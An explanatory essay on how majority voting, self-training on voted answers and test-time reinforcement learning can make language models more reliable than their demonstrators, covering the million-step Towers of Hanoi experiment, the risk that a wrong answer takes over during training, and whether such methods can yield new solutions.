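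The gap widens as the task gets longer. With forty critical moments, about one player in 1.6 million would get through them all, while the vote among 101 players would still almost always succeed. Each choice the vote produces is one that 70% of players would make, but almost no player would make all forty. A model can therefore play only ordinary moves and still end up hundreds of rating points above its demonstrators.

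*Odds Law* gives the general rule for tasks in which a single mistake means failure. If errors at different steps are independent, the chance of finishing is the product of the chances of getting each step right. Someone who errs on 1% of steps then finishes a task of 100 steps about 37% of the time, and a task of 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts. Even if errors aren't independent, the chance of failing the task is at most the sum of the chances of failing at each step.

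Long tasks also magnify the harm from shared errors. If only 40% of players choose correctly at the fifth moment, a single player still gets through all five 9.6% of the time. A large vote never does, because it always chooses wrongly there. A vote that picks the best option at 99 steps out of 100 would score very well on a test of separate questions but always fail a task that requires all 100 steps to be right.

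### How many votes a long task needs

Suppose a task has a million steps, each voter is right 90% of the time at each step, and we want the total chance of failure to be at most 1%. By the sum rule, it is enough for the vote's chance of failure at each step to be at most 1% divided by a million, or 10⁻⁸.

For two options, the earlier bound on the chance that a vote fails, from Hoeffding's inequality, becomes

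e^(−2n(p − ½)²).

At p = 0.9 this is e^(−0.32n), which falls below 10⁻⁸ once n reaches 58. The bound is loose, and an exact calculation shows that 31 votes are enough. So a voter who would normally fail within the first ten or so steps can complete a million steps with 31 times the work per step.

The number of votes needed per step grows slowly with the length of the task, because each extra vote shrinks the bound on failure by the same factor. By the same formula, a task a thousand times as long needs only about 22 more votes per step. Voter accuracy matters far more. At p = 0.6, the formula gives about 920 votes per step instead of 58.

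A fixed number of votes is also wasteful, since most steps are settled early. A better rule is to keep drawing votes until one answer is ahead of every other by k votes. With two options, we can work out its accuracy by pairing each sequence of votes with its mirror image, in which every right vote becomes wrong and every wrong vote right. If the right answer wins a sequence by k votes, the wrong answer wins the mirror image by k, and the first sequence is always [p/(1 − p)]^k times as probable as the second. These are therefore the odds that the rule picks the right answer. (They are also the odds from a single draw at a temperature of 1/k.)

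At p = 0.9, the odds are 9^k to 1. The table applies these odds to tasks of different lengths, with a total failure rate of at most 1%.

| Steps in the task | Fixed number of votes per step, by Hoeffding's bound | Lead needed | Average votes per step with that lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 6 | 7.5 |
| 1 million | 58 | 9 | 11 |
| 1 billion | 80 | 12 | 15 |

### A million steps without an error

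Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used this rule to solve a very long puzzle with a small language model. In the Towers of Hanoi, a player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2²⁰ − 1 moves, or 1,048,575. In earlier tests, leading models could usually manage five or six disks, which take 31 or 63 moves, but their success rate fell to zero with more disks.

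The researchers split the puzzle into single moves and used a separate call to the model for each vote. In each call, the model was given a description of the strategy, the positions of the disks and the previous move, and was asked to return the next move and the new positions. Once one answer was three votes ahead, the system passed it to the next step. The model was GPT-4.1 mini, which doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers.

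The system also discarded any reply that was too long or had the wrong format, because such replies were more often wrong. Replies of normal length had an error rate on the order of one in a thousand. If the rate were exactly one in a thousand, a single run without voting would contain about a thousand errors. Requiring a lead of three votes would make the odds against an error at each step about a billion to one, and the chance of any error in the whole run would be about 0.1%. The system solved the puzzle without an error.

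This calculation assumes that the model is equally likely to err at every step, which wasn't quite true. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 random steps, it never got the same step wrong both times. But over the full million steps, the first two votes were both wrong more often than independent errors would explain, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. If the model's most common answer had been wrong at that step, voting would probably have ruined the entire solution. Discarding suspicious replies reduced the number of these double errors, and Meyerson and colleagues suggest also rewording the question between votes.

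The experiment is strong evidence that voting can make a model reliable on a long task, but much weaker evidence that it can make a model good at tasks in general. The researchers supplied the strategy in every prompt, so the model only had to carry it out. They did this to separate following a plan from devising one. They also decided in advance what counted as a step.

Voting requires a way to cut the task into small steps. If each vote had to cover a hundred moves, a voter who is right 90% of the time on each move would produce a fully correct answer about once in 38,000 attempts. By Meyerson and colleagues' formula, the whole task would cost tens of thousands of times as much. Each step also needs an answer that different voters can state identically, and the right answer must be more common than any wrong one. A puzzle with fixed rules can be divided this way, but it is far less clear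 how to divide the writing of a good legal argument. In early tests on multiplying large numbers, the researchers also used model calls to propose and vote on ways to split the problem, and they describe the results as promising.

### Training a model on its own votes

Each new question requires a new vote. An alternative is to hold votes only during training and teach the model to give the winning answers directly.

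In *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) had PaLM, a language model with 540 billion weights, write 32 solutions to each question in several training sets. They then trained PaLM on every solution that reached the most common final answer to its question. They never used the correct answers, so some of the training solutions were wrong. But an answer that won with 30 of the 32 votes contributed 30 solutions, while one that won with eight contributed only eight. Since answers with more votes were more often right, wrong answers made up a smaller share of the training solutions than of the winning answers.

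On the school maths problems of GSM8K, the results were as follows.

| | One answer | Vote among many answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| After training | 73.5% | 82.1% |

After training, a single answer was nearly as accurate as a vote had been before. We would expect this if training had built the vote into the model's weights. The new vote's accuracy of 82.1% is more surprising, because a model that had only learned to repeat its old winning answers would have gained nothing from voting again. The test problems were different from the training problems, so the model must have learned something that carried over. Presumably it pooled votes across problems, as a network pools labels across images.

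The reasoning in the solutions was important. When Huang and colleagues trained only on the winning answers, without the reasoning, accuracy with one answer rose to 61.6% instead of 73.5%. They also trained a smaller version of PaLM, with 62 billion weights, on the large model's winning solutions. Its accuracy rose from 29.7% to 57.4%, slightly above the 56.5% of the large model it learned from. The margin is too small to be strong evidence, but we would expect an imitator to outperform its demonstrator when it learns from the demonstrator's votes rather than its individual answers.

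### Rewarding the most popular answer

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, trained the model with reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate the winning answers. In each cycle of their method, test-time reinforcement learning, the model writes 64 answers to a question and a program finds the most common one. Each answer that matches it gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0. The update makes rewarded answers more likely, and the next vote uses the updated model.

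The researchers trained on the test questions themselves, without the correct answers. The table shows the average accuracy of a single answer before and after this training. AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, and GPQA is the set of graduate-level science questions on which Bahuguna found that voting helped very little.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9% → 40.2% | 35.6% → 68.1% | 46.7% → 83.4% | 29.1% → 27.7% |
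| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7% → 15.8% | 28.6% → 48.9% | 32.7% → 73.0% | 24.9% → 26.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6% → 10.0% | 23.3% → 32.3% | 48.6% → 63.7% | 30.8% → 34.1% |

Zuo and colleagues found that this method raised accuracy beyond that of the original vote. For the smallest model, single answers to the AMC problems after training were over 20 percentage points more accurate than a vote among 16 answers had been before. If the method were applied to each question in isolation, it would gradually make the most common answer the only answer, as lowering the temperature does, and accuracy over many questions would stop at that of the original vote.

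The most common answers to some questions must therefore have changed. Zuo and colleagues explain this by saying that the model improves as it trains, so later votes provide better labels than earlier ones. This makes sense if learning to answer some questions helps the model answer others. For example, learning to solve an easy equation reliably can make the right answer to a harder problem the most common one, when before it was the second most common. The gains also carried over to benchmarks the model had not trained on.

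### Disputed explanations

It is less clear why the method works on questions where the vote is usually wrong. At the start of training on AIME, the most common answer was correct for only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Even when the label is wrong, an answer that is wrong in a different way still correctly gets a reward of 0, which Zuo and colleagues call a "lucky hit".

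The figure of 92% is less impressive than it sounds, because the model's answers were right only about 13% of the time. A rule that gave every answer a reward of 0 would have been correct for about 87% of them, and the model would have learned nothing from it. Learning depends on which answers get the positive rewards. If 17 answers out of 100 agree on a wrong number, ten are right and 73 are scattered among other wrong numbers, then 73% of the rewards are correct, but every positive reward goes to the wrong number.

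A better reason why these labels did little harm may be that they were scattered too. At the start, the most common answer to an AIME problem made up only 16.6% of the answers on average. With so little support, the winner can easily change from one vote to the next, and wrong winners on different problems have little in common. The wrong labels' effects on the weights may largely cancel, as those of random labels did in the experiments with handwritten digits, while the effects of correct labels add up.

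Some of the improvement probably comes from the model learning to finish its solution and state the answer clearly, which requires no new mathematical ability. Zuo and colleagues sorted the MATH-500 problems into five levels of difficulty and trained the smallest model on each level separately. Before training, it solved 25.9% of the easiest problems and 36.3% of those in the middle, so difficulty can't have been its main obstacle. It also wrote about 2,300 tokens for each of the easiest problems, with a limit of 3,072. After training, it wrote about 620 tokens for each and solved 71.2% of them. The gain on the hardest problems was much smaller, from 22.3% to 39.2%.

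*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier work by Shao and colleagues, in which models improved even with spurious rewards. If a model can improve with rewards that carry no useful information, an improvement after training on votes doesn't prove that the votes were informative. The same problem affects Zuo and colleagues' finding that, on MATH-500, training on voted answers worked almost as well as training on the correct ones. This could mean that the votes were nearly as good as the correct answers, or that the quality of the labels didn't matter much. The gains with Llama are some evidence that the effect isn't limited to one family of models, though they were much smaller than the gains with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

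### When a wrong answer takes over

Training on votes can also make a model permanently worse at some questions. Once a wrong answer wins, the reward makes it more common, so it wins the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how this loop can continue until the model gives the wrong answer almost every time. The paper also finds that wrong answers win much more often on harder questions, where the model has most to learn.

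This can happen even if the model starts out favouring the right answer. Suppose it gives the right answer 40% of the time, one wrong answer 35% and another 25%. With these shares, the right answer wins a vote of 51 only 60.5% of the time, according to List and Goodin's table. If a wrong answer happens to win the first few votes, the training updates may push it into the lead, and after that the votes will usually favour it. An ordinary vote can fail at these odds too, but without training the failure doesn't change the odds in the next vote.

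*Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks how often the winning answer changes from one step to the next. Fewer changes indicate that the model is settling on an answer, but they don't by themselves show whether that answer is right. Once a wrong answer has all the votes, there is no disagreement left to indicate the error.

The method also discards minority answers, a problem raised in *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026). On hard problems, these sometimes include the correct answer. An ordinary vote ignores a correct answer that appears in 5% of the samples, but training on the vote also makes that answer rarer, so a person or program that could have recognised it may never see it.

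Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning tries to break the loop by giving more weight to answers that pass an outside check. The check adds information that the model's own votes do not contain.

### Solutions that nobody would have found

How far these methods could take a model depends partly on what counts as a new solution. Zhang and colleagues expected people worried about superintelligence to cite their result, so they cautioned that removing errors is not evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond those of a human expert. They think the chess models show no new abstract reasoning.

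A vote on a single decision can only return an answer that somebody gave, so if the vote is right, at least one voter was right too. This limit doesn't apply to a whole task, where each step gets its own vote. Voting may then produce a long game without a blunder, or a puzzle solution with a million correct moves, that no demonstrator could have completed, even though many people would have taken each individual step.

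Cunningham distinguishes several standards that people often conflate when they call an AI superhuman. The easier ones require a model to make smaller errors than the average person, or than the best person overall. The hardest requires it to beat the best answer anyone gives to each question. Cunningham argues that removing noise and drawing on specialists can meet the easier standards but not the hardest one. Voting can at most match the best answer given to a question.

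Cunningham uses a model to identify three ways to go further. The model represents the truth as a curve, and each person has seen a few points on it and guesses the rest.

A model can interpolate between what different people know. If one person knows the left part of a curve and another knows the right, a model that learns from both can be more accurate in the middle than either of them. In the same way, a language model might translate between two languages even if no one person speaks both.

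A model may also have better priors than its demonstrators, meaning better assumptions about what patterns to expect. For example, a model might train on centuries of astronomical records containing a cycle that no astronomer has noticed. If asked where Venus will be on a certain night, it may imitate an astronomer and repeat the accepted theory. If it has to complete a record that begins "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", it may use the cycle and give a better answer, because learning to predict observations teaches a model about the world as well as about the people who describe it.

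Tacit knowledge is knowledge people use but cannot state. Someone may recognise a good summary but be unable to write one as good. A model that learns to predict how people would judge a text can search for the one they would rate highest. Cunningham cites work by Stiennon and colleagues in which people preferred a model's summaries to human ones 70% of the time, but notes that the human writers may have had a different goal. The model in that study learned from people's ratings, so it was no longer simply imitating what they wrote.

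When Cunningham published the essay in 2023, there was little evidence for any of these routes, and the essay gave no clear example of a question that a language model could answer but no human could.

### Combining facts that no one person knows

Abreu and colleagues tested a simple form of interpolation with their fictional facts. This time each simulated person knew everything about one of the 5,000 topics and wrote only true statements about it, so there were no errors for a vote to remove. Each test question required two facts from different topics. For example, one person might know where Glimmerhold died and another which country that place is in, but nobody knew both facts, so nobody could name the country where Glimmerhold died.

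The researchers trained a language model with a billion weights on six million paragraphs of single facts. They added up to 80,000 examples that combined two facts known to the same person, to show the model what such questions look like. With all 80,000, it answered 34% of the test questions correctly. Shortcuts that don't combine the facts, such as guessing the country that appears most often, would score 20%. Adding differently worded versions of the single facts raised the model's score to 37%.

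These models had learned nearly all the single facts but had difficulty combining them. When the model wrote out the intermediate step first, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Writing out that step split a question that no demonstrator could answer into two simpler ones, since one demonstrator could name the place of death and another could name the country it was in.

This is evidence that an imitator can give correct answers that none of its demonstrators knew. But the answers go only slightly beyond what the demonstrators knew, since anyone who read both people's paragraphs could have worked them out. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework does not cover "skill discovery", in which a model acquires an ability that isn't a combination of what its demonstrators could do.

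### Typical answers and rare ones

Voting moves a model towards its most typical behaviour, so it discards a right answer that appears in only one of a hundred samples.

Picking the best of many samples can work even when the right answer is rare, whereas voting needs it to be the most common answer. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) compares the two methods in the limit of many samples. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance that all N are wrong is (1 − p)^N, which shrinks towards zero as N grows, as long as p is above zero. With p at 1%, 500 samples contain at least one right answer 99.3% of the time.

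But selection also needs a way to recognise the right answer. Odds Law shows that when an answer passes a check, the odds that it is right are multiplied by the rate at which right answers pass divided by the rate at which wrong ones do. The check therefore has to be stricter when right answers are rarer. Suppose right answers always pass, and an answer has a 1% chance of being right before the check. If 10% of wrong answers also pass, passing raises that chance to only 9%. If 0.1% of wrong answers pass, the chance rises to 91%.

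Mathematics has an unusually strict check, because a computer can verify every step of a formal proof. For decades, mathematicians had asked whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some nontrivial closed subspace into itself. This is the invariant subspace problem. In December 2026, Anthropic published a paper in which one of its AI models proved that the answer is no by constructing a counterexample. Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports, in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), that a formal version of the proof passed computer proof checkers.

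A vote over people's answers couldn't explain such a result. Even if mathematicians had voted correctly on whether the answer was yes or no, they would not have had a proof. They could not have voted for the proof itself, because none of them had written it.

Voting on each step of the argument is harder to rule out, since it can produce a sequence that no person would complete. It does this by removing careless mistakes from a route that most people would take, which helps most when the route is very long. The Towers of Hanoi solution had over a million steps and a known strategy. The imagined proof is only five pages long, so careless mistakes are unlikely to explain why specialists failed for decades to write it. They more likely lacked an idea that the usual approaches had missed, and voting among people who follow those approaches would probably not produce it either.

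Such an idea could come from combining results from different fields, from searching through many attempts with a strict check, or from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Readers could not tell from the finished proof which of these had mattered, but the proof would be the kind of evidence that Zhang and colleagues say their chess models do not provide.
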